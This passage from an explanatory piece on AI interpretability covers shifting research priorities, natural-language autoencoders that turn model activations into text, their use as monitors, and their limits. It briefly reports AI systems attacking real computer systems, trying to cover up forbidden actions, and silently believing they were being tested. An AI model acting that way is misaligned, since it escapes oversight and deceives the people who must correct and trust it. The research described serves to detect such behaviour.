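These difficulties have affected what large research teams try to do. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering at Google DeepMind.

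Lindsey also gives two other reasons to study models' internal mechanisms. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were computing at the time. Written reasoning is becoming less informative, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps.

Tools that turn activations into text have made faster progress. Anthropic runs monitors based on them on its models in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Reinforcement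 learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers used other methods to check this.

The training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative anyway, but a description could include a false detail and still allow a good reconstruction. Even an accurate description shows only what information the activation contains, and the model may not use that information in its answer. Suppose the description of the activation just before a compliment is "the user is anxious about the poem and wants reassurance". The developer could delete the part about reassurance, use the second network to turn the edited text back into an activation, and patch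 that into the model to see whether the compliment disappears. They would also need to patch in a reconstruction from the unedited text for comparison, because reconstruction alone may change the answer.
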